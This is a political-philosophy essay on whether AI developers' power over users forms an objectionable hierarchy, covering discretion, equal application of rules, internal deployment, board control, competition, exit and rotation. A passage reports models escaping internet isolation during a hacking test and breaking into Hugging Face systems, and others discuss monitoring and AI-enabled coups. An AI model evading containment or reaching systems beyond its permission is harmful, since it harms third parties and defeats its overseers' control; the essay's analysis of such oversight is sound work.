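Rules can also restrict discretion too much. Kolodny thinks much of the value of an office lies in its holder's judgement about particular cases, and least discretion does not require officials to give that up. A rule that forbade answering any question about poisons would leave no room for favouritism, but it would also prevent a parent whose child had swallowed bleach from getting help.

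### Expanding missions and officials shaped by their office

Valliere accepts least discretion as a requirement but doubts that it works well, partly because a post shapes the person who holds it. Officials rarely ask how little discretion they need, and they pass their habits on to colleagues and carry them into other jobs.

Someone who has spent five years deciding what a model may say could easily mistake personal taste for good judgement. A company can check for this by giving the same case to two reviewers who don't know each other's answers. If they regularly disagree, the results depend on who reviews the case, and the company should either write a clearer rule or admit that it is relying on personal judgement. The check would miss a prejudice that both reviewers share, and they are likely to share one if they learned the job from the same people.

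Valliere also worries that organisations expand their aims. A developer's team created to block instructions for biological weapons might start blocking embarrassing jokes about the company. People could at least tell that the team had exceeded its original purpose. They couldn't if the purpose were as broad as benefiting humanity, because almost any new activity can fit inside it. Narrow written purposes for particular powers would therefore probably serve least discretion better than a noble purpose for the whole company.

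### The loyal guardian

Even perfect compliance with fiduciary duties may not be enough for equal standing. If a court put a healthy woman of fifty under her cousin's guardianship, he could be an excellent fiduciary, managing her money with great care, taking nothing for himself and keeping every receipt. She would still have to ask him before buying a car, so he would plainly be her superior.

Kolodny can explain this case. Like a kind master's power over slaves, the guardianship has no impersonal justification, because she can manage her own money. It could have one if she were in a coma. The example still shows that fiduciary duties cannot justify an office by themselves. They govern how someone uses a power, and people can attach them to a power nobody should have.

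Kolodny and republicans disagree about what legal enforcement adds. Republicans think the woman's cousin dominates her as long as he could misuse her money with impunity. For Kolodny, it is enough that the holder of a justified office actually follows impersonal reasons and uses no excess discretion. The law matters on his account because it makes compliance more likely and lets other people see whether the officeholder is complying. That is a good reason to want enforceable duties for AI controllers, since outsiders can seldom tell from a model's answers why someone made it answer that way.

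The objection is harder to meet when the power is very large and someone does need to hold it. Suppose a developer's board has an excellent reason to control a dangerous model, ignores profit and decides every case as well as anyone could. Billions of competent adults still have to live with its decisions. Kolodny does not think loyalty would be enough if the board's power were comparable to a state's. In his 2025 replies to critics, he grants that representatives who defy the people's will may be making the correct decision, and even the one they ought to make, but denies that the decision is democratic. Similarly, a board that withheld a model most people wanted released might be right to do so, but the people it overruled could still object that they did not have an equal say.

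## Whether AI developers live under the rules they impose

Fiduciary duties determine whose interests a board must serve, but not whether its members are subject to their own decisions. Even a board that never considers profit could exempt itself from every rule it makes for others. Equal application rules this out by requiring people with power to be as subject to its exercise as everyone else.

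On Valliere's account, officials can meet Kolodny's condition in either of two ways. They can be as inclined as other people to follow the orders they give, as when a minister obeys the speed limit she set. Or they can use their power in ways that affect them as much as anyone else. For example, a mayor who cuts off the town's water for repairs gives no order for anyone to obey, but she loses her own water too.

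### Why Kolodny ranks it last

Kolodny considers equal application the least important of the secondary factors, because some officials could not do their jobs if their own rules applied to them. Airport security staff forbid passengers to carry knives but have to handle the knives they confiscate. Passengers have no obvious complaint about this. Kolodny also accepts that an office without equal application can be acceptable if other factors temper it.

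Valliere doubts that many tasks need officials who are exempt from the rules, and thinks the risk of exempting them is too high even if some do. Exempt people often have better access to information and other resources, which they can use to secure and extend their position. Valliere adds that governments often fail to hold officials to the standards they enforce, and that capitalist businesses would probably collapse if their rules were strictly applied to everyone equally. Kolodny treats this difficulty as a reason not to insist on the factor, while Valliere treats it as a reason to give up the hierarchies.

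Valliere seems too strict about some exemptions. Forbidding airport security staff to handle knives wouldn't improve anyone's standing, and allowing it doesn't help the staff gain control of the airport. But the point about growing advantages is a good one where the exemption itself produces power. If a developer's staff can use a strong model to build the next one, while customers can't use it at all, the exemption extends the developer's lead. Equal application may therefore matter more for AI controllers than its place at the bottom of Kolodny's list suggests.

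### Rules that are general only on paper

Suppose a town council bans overnight parking on every street. All seven councillors have garages, but their neighbours in flats have to sell their cars. The councillors are as inclined to follow the rule as other people, so they satisfy equal application on Valliere's wording, although the ban clearly doesn't affect them as much. It would be better to require that rule-makers be both as inclined to follow a rule as other people and as affected by it, wherever both conditions make sense. Otherwise people in power could meet the requirement by making only rules they would never want to break.

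Legal scholars have a similar worry about the principle that laws should be general. Many take it to demand only formal equality, which could stop a state from treating groups differently to undo a hierarchy between them. Gowder (2023) argues that this reading is incoherent. On his account, the rule of law requires states to remove social hierarchies embedded in their laws, and what a law expresses matters as well as whom it names. For example, a parking ban meant to keep people in flats out of a neighbourhood expresses something insulting about them, while a ban with the same text meant to let snow ploughs through does not.

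A developer could make a rule like the parking ban by forbidding everyone, including its staff, from using its public model to look for security flaws. The staff could easily obey if they had another model without the restriction. Judging whether a rule burdens both the staff and the public requires knowing which models each group can use.

### What customers and staff may do

Customers must follow usage policies that the developer enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. The model should answer. If someone uses such an answer to steal, OpenAI treats this as human misuse and may act against that person's account.

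Customers have no similar power over OpenAI's staff. As Valliere points out, rules can apply equally only if somebody can monitor and correct the people who give the orders. A manager can do this when an engineer misuses a model, but it is harder to say who would do it if the chief executive misused one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets rules for the company's own use of models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model starts in research, where staff train and test it in environments cut off from the internet. It may then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for ordinary work, and finally to release. Before each move, a safety review must assess the model and its safeguards. Internal deployment is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet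 and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

Some of these rules treat staff and customers alike. The classifiers that block help with hacking and biological weapons have the same configuration in internal deployment as in the public version. Other rules are stricter for staff. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do in internal deployment, but only most of what they do for outsiders. When employees use its programming tool, Codex, an automatic reviewer also refers risky-looking actions back to them by default.

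This monitoring looks mainly for misbehaviour by the model, such as sending confidential data to an unauthorised address. It would probably not flag a director who used an unreleased model to plan a lobbying campaign, and the classifiers for hacking and biology would not apply. Staff also get each model before customers do. In research they use models that have not finished safety training, sometimes on a much larger scale than the public can. OpenAI gave the example of a group of 10,000 agents that it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

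Outsiders can be harmed by models they are not allowed to use. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, but OpenAI had chosen to run the test and could learn from it, while Hugging Face had no say in it.

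In a second episode that month, a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited, ordinary use by employees in ways that existing tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for some staff. The same month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use began. The November rules, as written, follow this order, since a model must pass tests of its behaviour before it leaves the isolated environment.

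Most of these rules seem to rest on company policy, not law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act, covers released models but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A customer who breaks a usage policy can lose a service they paid for, but if OpenAI's leaders break a company policy on internal use, the consequences depend largely on other people at OpenAI.

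### Whether a developer can bind itself

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that nobody can be bound by an obligation he owes only to himself, because he can release himself from it. This is a serious objection to any rule that a developer writes, interprets and can amend. The objection is weaker against an organisation than against a single ruler, because one person in a company can have the power to hold another to a rule.

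Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group therefore can't bind the leadership unless the committee sides with it. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group.

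OpenAI's later training proposals would let more people stop a run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and reward. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review this documentation, and that each could veto the run. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. The vetoes would prevent an executive from pushing a run through alone, but the reviewers all work for the same company, which can change the procedure.

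The power to amend the framework became important in August. Once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level in hacking. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

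OpenAI rewrote the rule just as it began to apply, which looks suspicious. But it also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run, and added monitoring with a computing overhead that Constantin put at about 20%. These sacrifices are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that the framework bound them, because they could have made the same sacrifices without any framework.

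One partial remedy is to delay amendments. The 27th Amendment to the US Constitution prevents members of Congress from voting themselves an immediate raise by delaying any change in their pay until after an election. A developer could likewise apply a weaker safety rule only to models whose training begins after the rule is adopted, while applying stricter rules at once. The developer could still repeal the delay, which is one reason to want enforcement by people outside the company.

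The interpretation of rules needs limits too. *The Rule of Law and Equality* sets out a principle of regularity, under which officials may use the state's coercive power only on a reasonable, good-faith interpretation of existing, reasonably specific rules. A ban on "irresponsible" internal use would fall well short of this standard because it could be interpreted as loosely as a mission to benefit humanity. A rule that no model may leave isolation before passing named tests would come much closer.

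The same work includes a principle of publicity, which requires officials to let people learn the rules, to explain on reasonable demand how they applied them, and to hear arguments from those they coerce. OpenAI meets part of this by publishing its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise the company's approach. Publishing the rules makes it harder to break one quietly, but it does not entitle anyone to an explanation.

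### Models that refuse their developers

Most rules for leaders depend on someone else noticing a violation. A developer can also train the model to refuse to take part in one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, lists an illegitimate seizure of power with the help of AI among the worst possible outcomes. It explicitly includes Anthropic and its employees among those who might attempt one. Belshaw's *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics* compares the role Anthropic gives Claude to that of a conscientious objector. Just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

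OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains similar limits, which the company calls red-line principles. One is that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate grave harms such as crimes against humanity. OpenAI committed itself to these principles "across all deployments of our models". Since it now calls employees' ordinary use "internal deployment", the red lines should cover staff as well as customers. It is less clear that they cover research, which comes before any deployment.

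If an executive asked such a model to help forge votes in an election, and its training had worked, it would refuse. The executive would then need engineers to retrain it or supply another version, and one of them might object or tell somebody. This kind of limit is therefore much better at stopping one person than at stopping a whole company that has agreed on a plan.

It also depends on the training, and Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but can rewrite it. Zvi observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic has not specified who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because so much of it will need revision. This is convincing for most of the text, but less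 so for the few passages that restrict Anthropic. The company could require wider agreement to weaken those passages than to change its advice to Claude on medical questions.

A developer could also leave its public specification unchanged and give its staff a model trained on a different one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* warns that a public specification full of democratic values would be "cold comfort" if the company used a more powerful internal model for research, security and lobbying, with instructions to serve the company. It also notes that a developer that publishes its full specification this year could keep the real one secret next year without breaking any promise, unless it had committed to continue publishing it. Developers could address both concerns by promising to publish the specifications of their internal models, or at least every difference from the public version.

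### Research exemptions and privileges

Some staff need models without the usual restrictions so that they can test how dangerous a model would be if thieves removed its safeguards. If this exemption has a good impersonal reason, it is like the airport staff's exemption from the ban on knives. It becomes a privilege if a researcher also uses the unrestricted model to help her brother's company outbid a rival.

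Access can be seen as a privilege when it depends on a person's employer rather than their task. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to vetted outsiders through two programmes, Daybreak for people who defend computer systems and Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that in November the company also began to let four organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. If outside researchers can get the same access for the same work, an employee who has it has little advantage over them.

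Employees who use an unreleased model for ordinary product work are harder to classify, because they are neither doing safety research nor enriching themselves. A carmaker's engineers also drive next year's model before anyone else, and few people would call that a hierarchy. But an AI model, unlike a car, can help design its successor. Using it that way has less to do with safety than testing it does, and may bring a much larger advantage.

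Leaders have more opportunity than engineers to exploit an exemption for their own purposes. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, recommends rules against using AI to seize power, in model specifications and in contracts with governments. Independent groups would test whether models comply. The report also recommends security that can stop even senior executives from getting unauthorised access to a model that lacks safeguards.

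This last recommendation comes closest to equal application, because it would put a chief executive under the same access controls as a junior researcher. A developer could begin with a rule that staff may use an unreleased model only on a recorded project, and that any exception needs approval from someone who does not report to the user. Executives can use the public version for everyday tasks such as writing a speech.

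## Limited scope and the ability to leave

Applying the same access rules to a chief executive and a junior researcher does not reduce the chief executive's power to decide how a model treats everyone who uses it. Four of Kolodny's primary factors do reduce power, by confining it to a chance encounter, to certain settings or to certain matters, or by letting people walk away from it.

### Where the limits work and where they fail

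Suppose a driver breaks down on a mountain road, and the only person who comes past with a tow rope can charge almost any price. The driver may resent the price, but because their dealings end within an hour, the person with the rope does not become the driver's superior.

Icardi describes an employer who offers an unemployed person a job with very low pay and terrible conditions. Icardi suggests that Kolodny's factors might temper their inequality, since they meet once, the employer can demand nothing at any other time, and the unemployed person can in principle refuse. Yet the employer still seems to be exploiting a superior position. One answer is that counting meetings is a mistake, because if every employer in town makes similar offers, the unemployed person is in the same weak position at each interview.

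Icardi borrows Gädeke's distinction between "opportunistic" and "robust" power. A mugger who finds someone alone in a park has opportunistic power, which disappears as soon as a passer-by turns up. Power is robust if it depends on how a society is organised, as when sexist norms make it easier for men to attack women. The power of AI controllers is robust in this sense, since a conversation with a chatbot may last only two minutes but the same people control the next one.

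Context limitation works well for a football referee, who can send a player off but has no say over anyone after the match. It works less well for the only judge in a small town. The judge's official power applies only in court, but people who expect to appear there one day may also defer to the judge elsewhere, for example by letting the judge win at golf.

Limiting what someone can command may also fail to temper their power. A librarian can fine readers for late books but can't tell them what to read. A parole officer may also control only a few things, but if these include where a parolee lives and when he may go out, they affect nearly everything else he does. The number of things someone can command is therefore a poor measure of how limited their power is.

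Escapability depends on what happens to people after they leave. Someone who dislikes a dance teacher can stop going to the class, but a nurse whose visa ties her to one hospital has to leave the country if she resigns. In Valliere's summary, Kolodny holds that a relation is less objectionable the freer people are to leave it, because it then depends less on force. He does not conclude that people who stay in a hierarchy have only themselves to blame.

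### Means and ends

Kolodny's example of the speed limit relies on the idea that power over people's means is less objectionable than power over their ends. Valliere objects that means are part of the environment in which people choose, and supports this objection with two further arguments. The first draws on the anarchist principle of prefiguration, that people should organise now in the way they hope to live later. A movement that follows a commander to win freedom may produce members who are mainly good at taking orders. The second is that controlling how people do something forms habits that affect what they do, and even who they become, in other parts of life. Valliere concludes that people should take an active and equal part in setting both the ends and the means of their lives.

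The distinction between regulating means and regulating ends has some value, but it is a matter of degree. A ban on driving through other people's gardens rules out almost no journeys. If the state closed every road except the one to the capital, it would still be regulating only means, but most drivers would end up in the capital. So it matters how many ends people can still reach by other means.

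General-purpose AI poses a further problem for Kolodny's distinction, because people also use it to choose their ends. A woman who asks a model how to qualify as a nurse already has a goal, but her brother, who asks whether he should give up his job at 45 and retrain, is still choosing one. If the model always starts with the financial risks, it may help decide the matter for him. A cautious friend might give him the same advice, but he can advise the friend in return. He has no comparable influence over the people who decided how cautious the model should be.

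### How much of life the systems reach

More than 1 billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the best evidence of what they use it for, a 2025 study in which the company's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance was the most common use. Together with writing and looking for information, it made up nearly 80% of the conversations.

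Over 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. About one in ten messages involved tutoring, or roughly 250 million of the 2.5 billion sent each day. In 56% of work messages, users asked the model to perform a task. In the 2026 figures, people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do or create something at work as outside it. Making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages worldwide, and to more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia.

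Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, found that in about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, although software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only accounts that individuals manage, and excludes business accounts and the programming tool Codex. A count of users' messages would also leave out the rental applicant in Nairobi, because the letting agent is the one using the model.

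Even so, the figures show that context limitation fails for many users. A mother might use one model to explain fractions to her daughter, draft a complaint to her landlord, and prepare for a meeting with her boss, so the same few people can influence all three tasks.

Wide use of a product does not by itself give its maker wide power, however. People use pencils in almost every part of life, but a pencil maker can't change what they write. An AI developer can change how its model responds in every setting with a single update. The effect in each setting may be slight, so the developer's power can still be limited in content even when it is no longer limited to particular contexts. But equal standing then depends more on those limits of content and on people's ability to leave.

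### What counts as leaving

Someone can leave AI controllers in three ways, which differ greatly in difficulty: by changing provider, by giving up AI altogether, or by getting away from the effects of other people's use.

Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can change providers in minutes, but switching takes much longer for an accountant who has spent two years building up instructions, templates and saved conversations, and who knows from experience which mistakes the model tends to make.

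A retired person may find it easy to give up AI altogether. A freelance translator could also give it up, but if her competitors all use AI and charge half as much, she may have to choose between using it and finding another trade.

Other people's use of AI is the hardest to escape. The applicant in Nairobi has no account she could close to avoid being screened by a model. She could look for an agent who doesn't use one, but there may be none. A citizen whose opponents have better AI for lobbying has a similar problem, because she cannot leave the society whose laws they are trying to change.

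Kolodny counts the ability to leave as a tempering factor only if people can leave the whole kind of relation. He cites Marx's point that workers under capitalism can leave any particular employer but cannot escape the class of employers. A mill worker who owns no land or machinery can quit his job, but he will soon need another employer.

The condition has to be this strict because people have a claim against standing beneath others, which changing superiors does not satisfy. Anderson's *Private Government* makes the same point about firms. Anderson begins one chapter by imagining a government that assigns almost everyone a superior, whose orders can change at any time without notice or appeal, and then identifies it as the modern workplace. Anderson rejects the reply that workers are free to quit, comparing it to saying that Mussolini was not a dictator because Italians could emigrate.

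By this standard, moving from one frontier developer to another is not an escape. But the comparison with employers isn't exact, because most workers need some employer for income, while many people who use frontier AI could still do without it. The translator is in nearly the same position as the mill worker, unlike the retired person. More people may end up in the translator's position as alternatives disappear. For example, someone who stops using AI for tax returns needs a human bookkeeper, and there may be none left in town.

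Sharp thinks Kolodny underrates partial escape. Being able to leave one's own rulers can be valuable even though everyone has to live under some state. This seems right, and it is compatible with what Marx says. A worker who can move to another mill still has a boss, but the boss has to be more careful about making threats. Being able to change provider can likewise make the controllers' power milder without ending the relation.

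### Whether competition limits power or multiplies superiors

Competition makes it easier to change provider, but it also increases the number of people who control powerful systems. Suppose Nairobi has 20 letting agencies, and all of them use one developer's model. If the people who control it decide to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, an applicant with such a gap loses her chance at every agency. If five developers supply four agencies each, the same decision by one developer removes her chance at only four.

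Five sets of controllers now have power over her, each with a fifth of the single developer's reach. If Kolodny's thresholds apply to each asymmetry separately, all five could fall below a threshold that the single developer's would exceed. Competition would then have removed her complaint, even though more people have some power over her.

This works only if the developers decide independently. Pettit's reply to another of Kolodny's arguments helps to show when they do. Kolodny argues that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, people are dominated by every group that could band together against them. Pettit replies that a group that might form does not yet have power. He contrasts this with a café full of hostile racists, where each customer knows the others would back him up if he told someone to leave. By the same reasoning, five developers that could agree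 to blacklist a researcher do not yet have the joint power to do it. They would be more like the café if each had learned from experience that the others would copy its bans.

Competition also limits the power to withhold AI much better than it limits the power to let people misuse it. If one developer refuses to serve the researcher, she needs only one of the other four to accept her. But if a journalist's enemies want to fake recordings of her, they need only one developer with lax rules, so each new developer is another group of people whose choices could expose her to harm.

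Sharp's first proposal for the state is to divide power among offices so that each official has less. He compares this to subsidiarity, the principle that the most local body capable of making a decision should make it, and to competitive federalism, in which regional governments compete for residents. Dividing a power differs from duplicating it, which would leave each of five competing developers able to release a dangerous model alone. Power over a release is divided when it needs the agreement of separate offices that train the model, test it and decide who may use it.

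Division has the opposite weakness, since any of the three offices could block a release that would help the researcher. Division also disperses very little power if all three offices report to the same chief executive. To disperse power in Sharp's sense, a developer would need offices whose holders the executive cannot dismiss, and some of those offices would probably have to be outside the company.

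### Keeping power in its own sphere

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that inequality is most dangerous when it spreads from one sphere of life to another. Goods such as money, political office and medical care belong to different spheres, each with its own principles of distribution. A woman who wins an election has more political power than the man she beat, but this does not make them unequal in general, as long as her office doesn't get her better medical treatment or a place for her son at a better school.

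Walzer distinguishes monopoly, in which a few people hold all of some good, from dominance, in which whoever holds a good can use it to get many other goods. He cares more about preventing dominance. On this view, it could be acceptable for a few people to control frontier AI if they couldn't turn that control into political influence or ownership of other industries.

One of his examples is Pullman, Illinois, a town that the railway carriage maker George Pullman built for his workers in the 1880s. Pullman owned the houses and ran the town as well as the factory, so a worker who displeased him could lose both job and home. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing. After the sale, the company still employed the workers but no longer owned their homes or ran their town.

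A similar separation could keep model developers out of the businesses that depend on them. Suppose a small company sells a tutoring app that runs on a developer's model. The developer can see how much the app is used and raise the price it charges the company, or launch its own app with a better version of the model. The US Congress set a precedent for forbidding this in 1906, when it barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because they could favour their own coal over a rival's. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan uses precedents like this one to argue for similar limits on dominant digital platforms.

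Separation has drawbacks. A developer that also ran a tutoring service might notice its model's mistakes sooner, and might charge less than two companies that each need a profit. It would also be hard to decide where the model ends and the downstream business begins, since a general chatbot is already a tutor. The case for separation is stronger in businesses such as banking or insurance, where a chatbot is plainly distinct from the business.

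AI also fits Walzer's picture less well than money does. A rich man has to convert his money into political influence, for instance by buying a newspaper, and lawmakers can try to stop him. The people who control a general-purpose model may not have to convert anything. If they train it to defer more to official sources, the change affects its answers on homework, medicine and politics at once. A ban on owning other businesses would not limit this power.

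### Licences, duties to serve and portability

Licences for particular sectors could limit power of this kind. A health regulator might approve one version of a model for use in hospitals and forbid the developer to change its behaviour there without further approval. Updates to the public chatbot would then not affect the hospital version. Power over the hospital version would pass partly to the regulator, whose authority would be limited to medicine. The regulator would need a fast procedure for urgent repairs, or hospitals could be stuck with a version with known faults. The licence would also not cover the public chatbot, so it would do little for someone who asks that chatbot about a rash.

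A duty to serve all customers would limit AI developers' power to refuse service. The law has long required common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, to serve anyone who pays, on reasonable and equal terms. OpenAI has said that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", and a legal duty would hold the company to that position even if its interests changed. Developers would still need to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, just as railways could turn away badly packed explosives. But developers would have to publish their grounds for refusal and apply them to everyone.

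The comparison with carriers is limited because a telephone company passes on what its customers say, while a model composes the answer. Equal access would therefore guarantee everyone the same model without limiting what its controllers could make it do.

Sharp also proposes making exit easier by design. How hard it is to leave a state depends partly on laws that people can change, including other states' rules about who may enter. In an earlier paper, *The Right to Emigrate*, he argued that the right to leave a country is partly a protection against social inequality. He concluded that this right entails a limited right to enter another country, and that states have a collective duty to set up a migration system in which people really can leave.

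The same reasoning applies to changing AI providers. The accountant's right to cancel is worth little if she loses two years of work, or if no other provider will take her on. Portability rules could require developers to export her conversations, instructions and files in a form that rivals can read, much as telephone companies have to let customers keep their numbers. A duty to serve would ensure that some rival accepted her. Her knowledge of the old model's mistakes would not transfer to the new one, so running both models side by side for a while might help her as much as keeping the files. Open models would make her ability to leave more secure, but with a greater risk of misuse.

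All of this makes it easier for customers to move between providers. To escape AI controllers altogether, they need alternatives that do not depend on the controllers' models, and somebody has to pay to keep those alternatives available. A city could require letting agencies to offer applicants an assessment by a person. The applicant in Nairobi would then depend on an agent again, who might play favourites, and she might wait weeks longer for an answer if nearly everyone else accepted the model's assessment. She could still prefer this, because an agent who treats her badly controls only one agency and she can try another.

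## Rotation and term limits

People who cannot escape AI controllers might at least see them replaced, either by rotation or by term limits, which stop anyone from holding a post beyond a set time. Neither measure makes the post less powerful, so the value of both depends on how much everyone else benefits when the holder changes.

### What a change of holder can do

Rotation can shorten the time anyone spends under a particular person. If a post has four-year terms, a woman who lives under it for 40 years has ten superiors instead of one. This helps her if one of them dislikes her, because she can wait for the next. But she is still under somebody for all 40 years, like Kolodny's restaurant server, who depends on one customer after another. Shorter terms can weaken her complaint but not remove it.

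Aristotle describes a more ambitious arrangement in the *Politics*, where free citizens take turns ruling and obeying. A university department with eight professors can do this by making each professor head for a year. The head assigns the early morning classes to colleagues who will soon be assigning them to her. One professor has power over the other seven each year, but over eight years they all have the same amount.

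Rotation can also prevent entrenchment, which means using a post to keep it. A chief executive who stays for 20 years has time to fill the board with friends and the senior jobs with people who owe him their careers. One who must leave after four years has less time, and knows that a successor will see the records. Rotation can prevent entrenchment even if very few people ever hold the post, but someone else has to be able to make the holder leave.

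### Elections and lots

Kolodny favours elected representatives. Sharp finds him too dismissive of both rotation and selection by lot, which Kolodny discusses on pages 337 to 339 of *The Pecking Order*. Sharp argues that equal influence is only part of Kolodny's own case for democracy, so a device that does little for equal influence could still temper a hierarchy in some other way, at least alongside elections.

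Kolodny's definition of equal influence gives him a reason to be cautious about selection by lot. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen before the draw, but afterwards a few hundred people decide, and the rest have no formal say until the next draw.

Kolodny's theory does rely on turnover. According to Sharp, equal influence tempers a hierarchy only if it is ongoing, so elections have to be regular. Wilson explains that the people also need "occupancy control", the ability to determine who holds office, and thinks that Kolodny's requirements point towards short terms. A president whom everyone fairly elected once, for life, would not meet these requirements, and neither would a company that changed its chief executive every four years but gave outsiders no part in the choice.

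Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, gives lotteries a much larger role. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that elections favour people who are rich, confident or well connected, and so close off power to most citizens. She proposes assemblies of 150 to about a thousand people, chosen by lottery from the whole population. The assemblies would set agendas and make laws, while other citizens contributed ideas online.

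Members of such an assembly would find it hard to entrench themselves. Nobody could campaign to win or keep a seat, and a company could not win over next year's members in advance because it would not know who they were. But voters could not punish members who did badly, since those members would be leaving anyway. Sharp's suggestion of using lots alongside elections seems sensible, because elections could give voters the control that a lottery does not.

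### How many people get a turn

Suppose ten people control the most capable AI systems and serve four-year terms. The table compares them with a 1,000-member assembly chosen by a new lottery every year, assuming nobody serves twice. The figure of 270 million is roughly the US adult population.

| | Ten seats, four-year terms | 1,000 seats, one-year terms by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Holders in 40 years | 10 × 10 = 100 | 1,000 × 40 = 40,000 |
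| Share of 270 million adults | One in 2.7 million | One in 6,750 |
| Share of 8 billion people | One in 80 million | One in 200,000 |

Neither arrangement comes close to ruling in turn. Even in the most favourable case, an American with 600 acquaintances would have less than a one-in-ten chance of knowing any former member. To give each of the 270 million adults one year in office every 40 years, the assembly would need 6.75 million members at a time.

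Ancient Athens did much better because it was small. Its council had 500 members, chosen by lot for one year, and no one could serve more than twice. So at least 10,000 men served in any 40-year period, from a citizen body of perhaps 30,000 at a time. Women, slaves and foreigners could not serve.

Aristotle's ideal is out of reach for AI controllers. Rotation among ten people could still shorten each person's hold on power and make entrenchment harder. An assembly chosen by lot could do the same and would also bring in people from outside the industry, but almost everyone would have only a chance of a turn rather than an actual turn.

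### Who can remove whom

Term limits have little effect if nobody can enforce them. At the main developers, the power to remove directors usually belongs to a few people whom hardly anyone can remove.

| Who holds the post | Who can remove them | Who chooses the people with that power |
|---|---|---|
| Four of Anthropic's seven directors | The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees |
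| Anthropic's other three directors | Any four of seven founders, who can direct 50.1% of the votes | Nobody, though a founder can lose the position |
| OpenAI's directors | The board of the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's board |
| Meta's directors | Mark Zuckerberg, who has over 61% of the votes | Nobody |

Anthropic had to disclose its arrangements before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. One lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company that the founders set up, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Wise's *Anthropic IPO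 Live* (2026) points out that the founders decide by majority, so four people can outvote everyone who bought stock.

The trust is a real check on the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic explained in 2023 that its board selects and oversees the company's leaders, so the trust's four directors could dismiss him even if the other three objected. But this works only if all four are in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, before the flotation, one of the four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, Amodei would have decided the result.

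The trustees serve one-year terms, but they elect their own successors and can re-elect one another. Neil Buddy Shah, the global health executive who chairs the trust, has been a trustee since 2023. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would then decide whether the trust can restrain the founders, although many of them depend on the founders for promotion.

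OpenAI's structure is simpler, because the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warns about a special share that would preserve this control even if the Foundation sold its 26% stake. The source of the Foundation's power matters little for equality, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to replace its board, so the Foundation's directors depend mainly on one another to keep their seats.

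At Meta, control comes from shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and other people own 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%, with 13% of the shares. Shares with extra votes usually lose them when sold, but the founder could sell three and still have a majority, with 100 votes to 90.

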